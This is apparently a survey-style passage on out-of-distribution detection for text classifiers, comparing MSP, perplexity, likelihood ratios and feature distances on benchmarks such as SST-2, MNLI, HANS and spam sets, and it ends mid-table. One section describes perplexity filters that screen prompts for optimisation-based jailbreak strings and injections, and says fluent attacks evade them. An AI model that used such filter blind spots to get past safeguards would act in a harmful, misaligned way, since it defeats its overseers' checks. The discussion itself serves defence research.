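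Length seems to affect MSP too. A long review usually contains several expressions of praise or complaint, so a sentiment classifier can be more confident about it than about a single sentence. This would make the longer OOD reviews harder to detect when SST-2 is ID, and MSP has an AUROC of only 66.2% against IMDB and 57.5% against Yelp. With the roles reversed, the short sentences would be easier to detect, and MSP reaches 82.6% and 85.9%. However, the classifier also loses more accuracy when it goes from long reviews to SST-2 (6.3 and 9.3 points) than the other way (at most 1.8 points). The pattern could therefore come from length, from the classifier's poorer transfer to SST-2, or from both.

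In one experiment, Arora and colleagues kept length equal by adding the same number of unrelated words, from 25 to 200, to ID and OOD examples. Every example began as a sentence from SST-2. The added text came from Wikipedia articles for the ID examples and from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, for the OOD examples. Perplexity's AUROC rose as the added text got longer, while MSP's changed less.

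This rules out length as the only reason for perplexity's advantage, but the test is still rather artificial. At 200 words, the added text is more than ten times as long as the average SST-2 sentence, so perplexity mostly reflects the difference between encyclopedia prose and online comments. Angry comments also contain the kind of words that a sentiment classifier responds to, so the added text is not pure background.

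### Should a detector flag texts that the classifier labels correctly?

In the 12 tests from 2021, MSP tends to detect OOD text better when the classifier loses more accuracy on it. MSP's AUROC is at least 75.6% in the five tests where accuracy falls by more than six points, and at most 67.1% in the other seven. The rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the AUROC is about 0.83 for MSP and 0.20 for perplexity. With RTE as ID and SNLI as OOD, the classifier is both more accurate and more confident on the OOD texts, so MSP falls below chance. With only 12 tests, which share six classifiers, these correlations are rough estimates, but the difference between them is large.

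Arora and colleagues observe this pattern and attribute it to a well-calibrated model being confident in its correct predictions on OOD text. They count this as a failure of MSP, but one could equally argue that texts the model classifies correctly should not be flagged.

Suppose a classifier trained on SST-2 receives 1,000 Yelp reviews, and a perplexity detector flags 95% of them as out-of-distribution. The classifier labels 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly. If it is equally accurate on the flagged reviews, rejecting them discards about 897 correct labels to avoid 53 wrong ones. For an SNLI classifier that receives 1,000 MNLI pairs, the same detection rate would discard about 740 correct labels to avoid 210 wrong ones.

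Hendrycks and colleagues had argued in 2020 that a model must generalise to OOD examples whenever possible, and detect them when they belong to no known class. In their tests, pretrained classifiers often did generalise. The team trained RoBERTa on reviews of one kind of restaurant (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese) and tested it on the other three. Over the 12 combinations, its accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.4 points. A classifier trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 89.6% on those, 90.0% on letters and 89.4% on face-to-face conversations. Perplexity detected genre changes like these in all 20 of the later MNLI tests.

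This view has since spread in image research. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), some researchers now define every image with a background shift as in-distribution because they consider generalisation the primary goal of machine learning.

#### The case for caution

Arora and colleagues defend abstention in safety-critical uses such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction does more harm. The usual alternative, adapting the model to the new domain, generally requires examples from that domain, which the developer may not have.

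Cost alone doesn't quite justify rejecting the Yelp reviews. The classifier gets 5.6% of them wrong, so sending them all to a person is worthwhile only if a wrong label costs more than about 18 times as much as a person's time to check one review. A developer with such expensive errors should send the SST-2 reviews to a person as well, because the classifier gets 6.2% of those wrong.

A better argument is that the developer can't know the 5.6% figure without labelled Yelp reviews. Before those exist, the change in accuracy could be anything from a small gain to a loss of 20 points. Shifts that look similar can affect accuracy very differently. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, it performed well after a shift between men's, women's and baby clothing, but poorly after a shift from baby clothing to music.

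On this argument, a flag is a reason to investigate, and the system does not have to reject such texts permanently. A person could label 200 of the flagged texts to estimate the model's accuracy on them. If accuracy is near 90%, the estimate would be within about four points, which is enough to detect the 12-point drop when a model trained on SNLI is tested on MNLI, but not the 1.8-point drop when one trained on SST-2 is tested on IMDB.

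*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) adds a case in which generalisation is the wrong goal, because a background shift can make the task ill-posed even though the labels haven't changed. The paper concerns images, but the same problem can arise with text. Suppose a faulty web form cuts every review off after five words. "I saw this film with" could begin a positive or a negative review, and no classifier could tell which, so the right response is to discard the prediction. Perplexity might well detect such fragments, and MSP should too if the classifier is uncertain about them, so the example supports detection in general more than it supports either score.

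#### Detecting a shift and predicting an error

Much of the dispute comes from the use of one name for several tasks. Researchers who work on *failure detection* want the system to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, wherever the input came from. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) and *TrustLoRA* (2025) both define the task in roughly this way. *New-class detection*, as *ImageNet-OOD* describes it, rejects only inputs from unseen classes. The tests in this section ask for something else again, the detection of any shift. The three tasks treat the same texts differently:

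| Text | Any shift | New classes only | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain, correct label | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Familiar domain, wrong label | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| New domain, correct label | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| New domain, wrong label | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Unseen class | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A detector can be perfect at detecting a shift in the data and useless at predicting the classifier's errors. On an equal mix of SST-2 and Yelp reviews, a detector that flagged every Yelp review and nothing else would have an AUROC of 100% for detecting the shift. But it would flag 47% of the classifier's errors and 50% of its correct predictions, so its AUROC for predicting errors would be about 49%. With SNLI and MNLI, where accuracy falls by 12 points, the same kind of detector would reach only about 61% for predicting errors.

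Li and colleagues object that MSP measures uncertainty about the label, not about the input's origin. This objection matters less for failure detection, where uncertainty about the label is much closer to what one wants to know. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in 2016 for finding both misclassified and OOD examples. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* reports that methods designed for OOD detection are not well suited to failure detection.

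Across the 12 tests, MSP tends to be lower, relative to ID texts, on datasets where the classifier makes more errors. This doesn't prove that MSP predicts which shifted texts the classifier will mislabel. For example, the Yelp reviews with low MSP may not be the ones it mislabels. Checking this would require comparing each review's MSP with whether its predicted label is correct, but the published AUROCs compare only ID with OOD texts.

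Researchers can measure this more directly with *selective classification*, in which the system answers only the inputs with the best scores. They plot performance against coverage, the share of inputs answered. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) does this on four mixtures of ID and OOD text, one of which adds film reviews from SST-2. It removes the texts that score lowest on MSP, the energy score or DICE, which uses only the most influential weights in the classifier's last layer. The paper's own method gives the best curve on the measure it reports. MSP, energy and DICE all come from the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether perplexity would have removed more or fewer errors.

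Combining the tasks is also harder than it looks from the table. *TrustLoRA* notes that it is hard for a classifier to tell known classes from unseen ones when inputs from the known classes have also undergone a background shift. For example, a customer-service system that starts to receive transcribed phone calls instead of typed messages may assign a lower MSP to every request, including those it can handle, which would make new kinds of request harder to pick out.

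### Inputs from another task

MSP owes much of its standing in text classification to a different kind of test. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2 and gave them validation texts from five datasets made for other purposes. Neither "positive" nor "negative" is a sensible answer to such a text. The results for MSP with the large version of RoBERTa were, in percent:

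| OOD texts | AUROC | FAR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (posts to discussion groups) | 90 | 22 |
| Multi30K (image descriptions) | 89 | 61 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 90 | 36 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 92 | 29 |
| WMT16 (sentences for translation) | 83 | 65 |
| Average | 88.7 | 43.0 |

These were good results for the time. Models without pretraining had average AUROCs between 49.3% and 72.5%, while the two sizes of BERT had 88.1% and 88.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues considered confidence scores the state of the art for detectors with no access to outlier data. Chen and colleagues credit Hendrycks's group with showing that MSP is a strong baseline for pretrained models.

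The FAR95 figures are worse. The detector has to flag 36% of ordinary film reviews to catch 95% of the RTE texts. The AUROCs for 20 Newsgroups and Multi30K are almost the same, but the false alarm rate is nearly three times as high for Multi30K, so the classifier must be giving confident sentiment labels to a fair number of plain image descriptions. Hendrycks and colleagues called detection with pretrained models "still far from perfect".

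Arora and colleagues left such pairs out of their comparison, partly because they expect users to know what a system is for. They also criticize earlier work for using arbitrary pairs of datasets from different tasks. RTE differs from SST-2 in subject, style and format, and the sentiment labels don't apply to it, so a high AUROC on that pair doesn't show which difference the detector picked up. The 2021 tests separated these differences, and with SST-2 as ID, MSP's AUROC was only 57.5% to 66.2% on reviews from other sources. MSP seems to respond much more to the absence of a fitting label than to an unfamiliar kind of review.

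Chen and colleagues brought the cross-task tests back in 2023 because real inputs can change in both ways at once. MSP had an average FAR95 of 70.0% with SST-2 as ID and six other datasets as OOD, and 50.0% with 20 Newsgroups as ID. The SST-2 average isn't directly comparable with the much better 43.0% from 2020, because Chen and colleagues used the smaller RoBERTa, added a dataset of questions and fixed ID recall instead of OOD recall.

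Neither team reports perplexity on these pairs. It should do well under the factorisation argument, since both the background and the semantic features change. The tweets are a reason for doubt, because if the other task's texts are more predictable than the ID texts, perplexity could rank them as more in-distribution.

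## Which texts mislead each detector?

Researchers write or alter *challenge data* to expose a model's weak points. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses eight such sets as OOD data, one against IMDB film reviews and seven against MNLI, and both detectors do badly on most of them. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity | MSP | Oracle | Main shift |
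|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Counterfactual IMDB | 53.5 | 63.7 | 77.5 | Semantic |
| MNLI | HANS | 98.3 | 55.0 | 100.0 | Background |
| MNLI | Negation | 44.5 | 60.5 | 99.9 | Background |
| MNLI | Spelling Error | 43.9 | 57.7 | 98.4 | Background |
| MNLI | Word Overlap | 42.4 | 61.7 | 99.8 | Background |
| MNLI | Length Mismatch | 19.6 | 51.6 | 100.0 | Background |
| MNLI | Antonym | 4.5 | 55.3 | 97.3 | Semantic |
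| MNLI | Numerical Reasoning | 27.5 | 75.8 | 99.7 | Semantic |

Perplexity is excellent on HANS, but on the other seven sets it is near chance or far below it. MSP does better on those seven, but its AUROC exceeds 64% only on Numerical Reasoning. Contrary to the pattern in natural text, MSP has the higher AUROC on four of the five background shifts.

### How researchers built the sets

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. For example, one worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a reviewer's description of a scene in a sports film, and changed the rating from 3 stars to 8.

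The other seven sets consist of sentence pairs like those in MNLI, each with a *premise* followed by a *hypothesis*. The hypothesis can follow from the premise (*entailment*), conflict with it (*contradiction*) or do neither (*neutral*).

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated HANS from 30 sentence templates. Every hypothesis reuses words from its premise. For example, one pair has the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the templates, although Arora and colleagues describe the whole set as non-entailment.

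The remaining six are stress tests from Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. A program made five of them by altering sentences from MNLI's development set:

| Set | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Word Overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Length Mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise |
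| Spelling Error | Swap two letters in one word, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard |
| Antonym | Pair a sentence with a copy in which an antonym replaces one word |

For Numerical Reasoning, the program took sentences from algebra problems and changed a number or added "more than" or "less than". It might pair a premise about 350 pounds of cement with the hypothesis that there are less than 750 pounds.

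### Cues that stop working

A classifier can learn a shortcut that works on its training data and stay confident when the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training examples whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The hypothesis followed from the premise in 2,158 of them and didn't in 261, so a classifier that always answered "entailment" would be right on 89% of these examples.

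The four networks trained on MNLI, including BERT, behaved as if they had learned this shortcut. They nearly always answered "entailment" on HANS. On the half where that answer is wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases.

Arora and colleagues explain MSP's AUROC of 55.0% on HANS in the same way: the word overlap that helped RoBERTa during training is still present, so its confidence stays high. The FAR95 of 73.1% means that about 27% of MNLI examples have a higher MSP than 95% of the HANS examples. Against the other 73% of MNLI, a random HANS example has the higher MSP about 60% of the time. RoBERTa therefore seldom reaches its highest confidence on HANS, but it tends to be more confident there than on most of MNLI. Some of this confidence may be justified, since the shortcut gives the right answer on half of HANS, but the 2021 paper doesn't report RoBERTa's accuracy on the set.

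The reverse shortcut also causes errors. When Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to a hypothesis, its overlap with the premise fell and their networks often switched to "neutral". The best network's accuracy fell from 74.2% on ordinary MNLI to 47.2% on the altered examples. These networks were older than RoBERTa, but the drop shows why a developer would want to detect such inputs. MSP's AUROC on them is only 61.7%.

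The counterfactual reviews are a less clear failure. Kaushik and colleagues found that an older type of network trained on IMDB scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on edited ones. The score fell partly because mentions of a film's genre predicted sentiment in IMDB, and the edits reverse the sentiment but usually leave the genre alone. Genre therefore isn't independent of the label in IMDB, although the factorisation argument requires it to be.

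BERT did better on the edited reviews. RoBERTa may well have labelled most of them correctly, in which case a high MSP would be appropriate. Whether these reviews should count as OOD is also debatable, since they are coherent film reviews for which "positive" or "negative" is a valid answer, and even the oracle reached only 77.5%.

MSP does best on Numerical Reasoning, at 75.8%. Most of MNLI doesn't involve quantities, so the classifier may have learned fewer misleading cues about them.

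### Small edits

Changing a few words barely affects perplexity, because it is computed from an average over the whole text. Suppose an example has 40 tokens, and an edit replaces a token of probability 0.15 with one of probability 0.001. The logarithm of perplexity rises by about 0.125. If its standard deviation among ordinary examples is 0.5, the AUROC for detecting such edits is only about 57%.

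Perplexity's AUROCs on Negation and Word Overlap are 44.5% and 42.4%. Arora and colleagues attribute these failures to small shifts, but a small rise in perplexity would put the AUROC slightly above 50%. The added phrases may be easier to predict than the rest of the example, since "is true" is a likely continuation of "and true".

The 43.9% for Spelling Error is harder to explain. A misspelling nearly always makes a text less predictable, so if the altered and unaltered sets contained the same sentences, the AUROC should be above 50%. The sets presumably differed in some other way, perhaps in how the sentences were selected or formatted. If so, that difference could have lowered the results for Negation and Word Overlap too.

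Perplexity's 53.5% on the counterfactual reviews may have a second cause. Kaushik and colleagues took the original reviews from IMDB's training split, and Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their models on that split. GPT-2 had therefore probably been trained on much of the wording in each edited review, which would lower its perplexity and offset some of the effect of the edits. The reduction may have been small, because GPT-2 was fine-tuned for only one pass over the data.

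### Repetition

Perplexity does worst on Antonym, Length Mismatch and Numerical Reasoning, where the text repeats itself. Once a language model has processed a phrase, it can give a second copy a very high probability.

In a made-up example, a premise of 12 tokens has a perplexity of 40. If an ordinary hypothesis of the same length has a perplexity of 20, the premise and hypothesis together have a perplexity of about 28. If the hypothesis instead copies the premise except for one antonym, the 11 copied tokens might have a perplexity of 1.5 and the antonym a probability of 0.001. The pair then has a perplexity of about 10, because the copied tokens lower it more than the antonym raises it.

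The algebra sentences in Numerical Reasoning should be unfamiliar to a model fitted to MNLI, but repetition evidently lowers their perplexity more than unfamiliarity raises it. HANS repeats words too, yet perplexity detects it almost perfectly. Its sentences are short, so there is less to copy, and McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which nearly any noun can go with any verb, which probably makes the next noun hard to predict.

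Arora and colleagues tested only artificial repetition, but similar repetition could occur in a real system, for example when a visitor pastes the same complaint into a form several times.

### The same problem in image models

Image researchers had already found that a generative model can assign a higher likelihood to OOD inputs than to its own training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The images in both sets are the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

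They found the same reversal when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.96 bits for clothing, 1.83 for digits). It also occurred in other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece much as GPT-2 predicts text. But a model trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than house numbers.

For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the variance of the data and the curvature of the model's density. In one dimension, for example, a wide bell curve fitted to spread-out training points is highest in the middle, so new points clustered tightly near the middle get a higher average density than the training points.

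*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the reversal is particularly likely when the new data is "simpler" than the training data. Information theory can make this more precise. When a model *p* scores inputs from another distribution *q*, the average negative log-likelihood is

H(*q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The entropy H(*q*) measures how unpredictable the inputs are even for a perfect model of *q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*q* ‖ *p*) measures how much worse *p* predicts them than that perfect model would. An OOD detector should respond to the divergence, but the likelihood also includes the entropy.

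The 2018 results allow a rough estimate of both terms. A Glow model trained on house numbers uses 2.06 bits per dimension to encode them, and one trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.39, so the wrong model adds about 0.33 bits. But house numbers are much simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, which take 3.46 bits under their own model, about 1.4 more than house numbers take under theirs. The same reasoning applies to the antonym pairs, whose second sentence is almost completely predictable from the first, and probably to the Wikipedia comments that got a lower perplexity than tweets.

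Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption about OOD data. The ideal score is a ratio of OOD to ID density, so using the ID density alone assumes that every string of characters is equally likely as an OOD input. Hardly any of these strings are meaningful language. They therefore replace the likelihood with a likelihood ratio. Their 2025 experiments also show that much larger models don't remove the reversal. With total likelihood from Llama or Mistral, the AUROC was as low as 0.8%, which they attribute to text length. Perplexity largely avoids the effect of length, but it still scores predictable text as more in-distribution.

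### Typical sets

Perplexity's AUROC of 4.5% on the antonym pairs means it separates them strongly from in-distribution text, but in the wrong direction, since the pairs usually have lower perplexity. A *two-sided test*, which flags unusually low perplexities as well as unusually high ones, would catch many of these pairs.

The theoretical reason for such a test is that the most probable outcome can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly all the sequences that occur contain between about 80 and 98 heads. Each of these is less probable than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them. Together they form the *typical set*, the outcomes whose average negative log-probability is close to the entropy of the distribution.

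Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that this explains the image results. Their model of CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high likelihood but never generates images that look like them. They propose to flag inputs outside the typical set, whichever side they are on. For text, a corresponding rule would accept *x* if

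|log PPL(*x*) − *h*| ≤ *ε*

where *h* is the average log-perplexity of ID text and *ε* sets how far a text may deviate from it.

The image version averages the negative log-likelihood over a batch of inputs and compares the result with the average over the training data. Repeated random samples from held-out in-distribution data determine the threshold. The method detected several of the difficult image sets from 2018, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the type of generative model.

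A text classifier usually has to judge one input at a time, which is harder than judging a batch. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet successfully applied typicality to single inputs from general distributions. A two-sided test can also miss a text that is both unfamiliar and repetitive, because unfamiliarity raises perplexity and repetition lowers it, which can leave the perplexity in the normal range.

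### What a two-sided test costs

To estimate the cost, suppose that log-perplexity follows a bell curve of the same width in the ID and OOD data. Let *x* be the score of an ID text and *y* that of an OOD text, both measured from the ID average. The two-sided test ranks the pair correctly if *y* is farther from zero than *x*, which happens when *y* − *x* and *y* + *x* have the same sign. Under these assumptions, the difference and the sum are independent, and each is positive with a probability equal to the original AUROC, *a*. The two-sided AUROC is therefore

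*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

On the antonym pairs, the AUROC would rise from 4.5% to 91.4%. It would also rise to 68.5% on Length Mismatch and 60.1% on Numerical Reasoning, but it would stay near 51% on the three MNLI sets with small edits.

Other results would get worse. Average AUROC over the 12 background shifts between sentiment and inference datasets would fall from 87.9% to 80.8%. With IMDB as ID and Yelp as OOD, AUROC would fall from 77.9% to 65.6%, slightly below MSP's 67.1%. On unseen news classes, it would fall from 60.2% to 52.1%. These are estimates, since the real distributions won't have exactly this shape.

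A developer can reduce the cost by flagging fewer texts on the low side. The same assumptions give the following detection rates when each rule flags 5% of ID texts:

| ID texts flagged | Yelp reviews caught (IMDB as ID) | Antonym pairs caught (MNLI as ID) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% of perplexities | 29% | 0% |
| Highest 4% and lowest 1% | 25% | 53% |
| Highest 2.5% and lowest 2.5% | 19% | 67% |

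The middle rule seems a reasonable default for a system that may receive repetitive text. It loses four percentage points of recall on Yelp but catches about half of the antonym pairs.

### Perplexity as a screen for prompts

Developers can use perplexity to screen the prompts that a language model receives. Some attackers use optimisation programs to find strings that make a model misbehave, and these strings often look like gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests a filter for them, based on the perplexity of the whole prompt or of short windows within it. Windows help because a short strange passage may barely raise the perplexity of a long, otherwise ordinary prompt. But code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity, so the filter may reject legitimate prompts, and one threshold may not suit every topic. *Detecting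 Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) lists technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon as other likely false alarms. Its main benchmark therefore matches harmless and adversarial prompts by perplexity, so that a detector can't succeed just because the harmless ones are easier to predict. A perplexity filter is also expected to miss attacks written in fluent language.

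## Can perplexity be repaired, or both scores replaced?

A text can have a low perplexity because it resembles the ID data or because any language model could predict it easily. A likelihood ratio between two language models separates these causes and corrects many of perplexity's failures. Some researchers instead replace both scores with distances between a network's internal features. In the 2023 tests by Chen and colleagues, these distances did better on average than MSP and perplexity, but no single distance was best for both background and semantic shift.

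### Why the best score is a ratio

Suppose a developer accepts false alarms on 5% of ID texts and wants to catch as many OOD texts as possible. Flagging a particular text uses up some of the 5%, in proportion to its probability among ID inputs, *p*_in(*x*). It also catches some OOD inputs, in proportion to its probability among those, *p*_out(*x*). The developer gets the most out of the 5% by flagging the texts with the highest values of

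*S*(*x*) = *p*_out(*x*) / *p*_in(*x*)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other score catches more OOD texts at the same false alarm rate.

Suppose a particular rhyming review makes up 0.1% of a film-review classifier's ID inputs and 0.01% of its OOD inputs, while the message "Thanks!" makes up 1% and 30%. A density detector flags the rhyming review first because it is rarer among ID inputs. But the review's OOD-to-ID ratio is 0.1, compared with 30 for "Thanks!", so the developer should flag "Thanks!" first.

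The developer doesn't know *p*_out and can't avoid the problem by leaving it out, because a detector that uses only the likelihood behaves as if OOD inputs were uniformly random strings.

Perplexity involves a similar assumption. A text of *T* tokens has a perplexity above 50 exactly when its total likelihood is below (1/50)ᵀ. A threshold of 50 therefore flags texts that the language model gives less probability than a model that assigns 1/50 to every token would. This corrects for length but still treats OOD text as a random sequence.

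### Better stand-ins for OOD text

Zhang and colleagues call any distribution used in place of *p*_out an "OOD proxy", and describe several earlier detectors in these terms. Ren and colleagues' 2019 proxy is a model of the background statistics. If this model and the ID model give the background features the same probability, those features cancel in the ratio, and only the semantic features affect the score. That should help detect unseen classes, where unchanged background features add noise to perplexity. But it should also make the detector worse at identifying a new domain, which is what perplexity does best.

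Gangal and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to text with two LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time. They trained the background model on random combinations of words from the vocabulary. These combinations consist of real words but have no grammar, so they are still unlike most things people type.

Jin and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained GPT-2 as the proxy and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the ID data. They included this ratio as a baseline, and it did worse than their own detector, which used contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to place related texts close together and unrelated texts far apart.

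In 2025, Zhang and colleagues returned to the same ratio with much larger models, Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion):

*S*(*x*) = *p*_pretrained(*x*) / *p*_fine-tuned(*x*)

They argue that OOD inputs are nearly always meaningful human language, and that a model pretrained on a vast amount of text approximates such language reasonably well. Many developers already have both the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning needs no class labels.

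When the two models share a tokenizer, the ratio has a simple relation to perplexity:

log *S*(*x*) = *T* × [log PPL_fine-tuned(*x*) − log PPL_pretrained(*x*)]

The score is high when fine-tuning has made a text harder to predict, or not much easier. So a text no longer counts as familiar just because it was always easy to predict.

The entropy formula for the likelihood paradox makes this more exact. For texts from some distribution *q*, the entropy H(*q*) is the same under both models, so it cancels, and the average of log *S* is

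KL(*q* ‖ *p*_fine-tuned) − KL(*q* ‖ *p*_pretrained)

For ID texts this is negative if fine-tuning has worked, because the fine-tuned model is closer to the ID distribution. For OOD texts it should be closer to zero or positive. The same cancellation should help with the antonym pairs that perplexity ranks in the wrong order, because both models can predict the copied words almost perfectly and those words barely affect the ratio.

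### How well does the ratio work?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10 to 20 passes over the ID texts using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With 20 Newsgroups posts as ID and SST-2 film-review sentences as OOD, the AUROC was 0.8% for total likelihood from Llama-7B and 100.0% for the ratio.

The posts are much longer than the sentences. This explains the first result, but it may also account for some of the ratio's success, because log *S* is a sum over tokens. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the perplexity of a 200-token post from 20 to 15, and that of a 20-token film-review sentence from 60 to 45. Both fall by a quarter, but log *S* is about −58 for the post and −6 for the sentence, so the detector would rank the sentence as more OOD-like.

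The result for IMDB is therefore more convincing. Its reviews are also long, and the ratio raised the AUROC on them from 75.5% to 100.0%. A developer could also divide log *S* by the number of tokens to remove the direct effect of length.

Detecting unseen kinds of request to a dialogue system is a harder test. The table gives AUROC in percent. Total likelihood and the ratio are computed with Llama-7B. The last column is a distance score by Podolskiy and colleagues (2021) that uses the ID labels. Zhang and colleagues reran the older methods on the same data splits. They count 13 ID classes in ROSTD, one more than Chen and colleagues.

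| Dataset | ID classes | Total likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Jin and colleagues | Distance with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 13 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 97.8 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 82.1 | 91.7 | 90.2 | 98.2 |

The ratio improves on total likelihood everywhere, but on CLINC150 it scores 6.5 points lower than the distance score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dataset's 150 labels give the distance score much more information than the few labels in the other datasets. Plain MSP also benefits from these labels. It reached 95.7% on CLINC in Chen and colleagues' tests with the far smaller RoBERTa-base, although their set-up may differ in other ways.

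Zhang and colleagues attribute the ratio's advantage over Jin and colleagues' method to the size of the newer models, but their results offer limited support for this. On CLINC150 the lead is 1.5 points, and going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowers the ratio's AUROC slightly, to 91.5%. The much larger increase in size from GPT-2 to Llama may still matter, but Llama also differs from GPT-2 in its pretraining data and design.

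#### When plain likelihood wins

Spam filtering shows what happens when the proxy is a poor description of the OOD text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on legitimate messages from four datasets and treated spam as OOD. In a further test, they replaced the pretrained model with one fine-tuned on spam. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Total likelihood | Ratio, pretrained proxy | Ratio, spam proxy |
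|---|---|---|---|
| LingSpam | 55.2 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Enron emails | 72.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| SpamAssassin | 96.4 | 96.0 | 99.8 |
| SMS messages | 96.0 | 86.6 | 100.0 |

The ratio does far better on LingSpam and Enron, but more than nine points worse on SMS messages. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. A misspelled message is improbable under both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, so dividing one likelihood by the other removes much of the evidence that the message is unusual. The ratio has a milder version of this problem on SpamAssassin, because the emails contain headers and other structured data unlike ordinary language. Length could also have contributed, since total likelihood flags long messages, which helps if the spam is longer than the legitimate messages.

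The spam proxy does well on all four datasets, as expected from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But training it requires spam, so it doesn't solve the standard problem, in which the developer has no OOD examples. With spam available, an ordinary classifier is nearly as good. A support vector machine, which takes much less compute to run than Llama, had an AUROC of 99.7% on the SMS messages.

#### Which model supplies the likelihood?

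Zhang and colleagues don't make clear which model produced the total-likelihood results they label "LH", and this affects how to read these comparisons. They define LH with the symbol *p*_θ, which stands for a model of the ID data in their background section but for the pretrained model where they introduce the ratio. If LH comes from the pretrained model, it is not the density detector that perplexity represents, because that model has never learned which texts are ID.

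The high scores on dialogue requests would be easier to explain if the likelihood score (LH) came from the fine-tuned model. A pretrained model could reach 96.0% on ROSTD only if the unknown requests were less probable in general. The definitions are consistent with either model, so the gap between likelihood and the likelihood ratio is not a reliable estimate of how much a proxy adds to a model of the ID data. The gap also compares the ratio with likelihood rather than with perplexity, which would have removed most of the effect of length on the 20 Newsgroups tests.

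*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to likelihood ratios in general. Running two language models on every input takes a lot of computation, and the method assumes that the base model covers every kind of anomaly. The SMS result supports the second objection. How much memory and computation the two models need depends on the system. With LoRA, both models can share one copy of the original weights, but each text still needs two passes through a network with billions of parameters.

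### Distances between features

A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding or feature vector, before it computes its output. A distance score compares the embedding of a new text with those of the ID training texts. The score can detect differences between embeddings that don't affect the classifier's output, so it can use information that MSP loses.

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how widely the training embeddings spread in each direction. Chen and colleagues compute it as

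MD(*x*) = min_*c* (*z* − *μ*_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_*c*)

Here *z* is the text's embedding, *μ*_*c* is the mean embedding of the training texts in class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The minimum picks out the nearest class. (Strictly, this is the square of the distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking.)

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25 in the training texts. A text 2 units from the class mean along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, while a text 2 units away along the second has one of 2²/0.25 = 16. Both texts are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. When Ganguly and colleagues compared the two measures on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.4% and Euclidean distance 73.3%.

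A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance from the new text to the *k*-th closest training text, usually after scaling all embeddings to the same length. It needs no class labels and makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, but the system has to store the training embeddings and search through them. Setting *k* above 1 prevents a single odd training text from making every new text near it look in-distribution.

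#### Before or after fine-tuning?

A developer can take the embeddings from the fine-tuned classifier or from the pretrained network it started as. Chen and colleagues tested both with RoBERTa-base, on the same four background shifts and four semantic shifts that they used for MSP and perplexity. The average AUROCs, in percent, were:

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.5 | 77.8 |
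| Perplexity | 74.3 | 61.0 |
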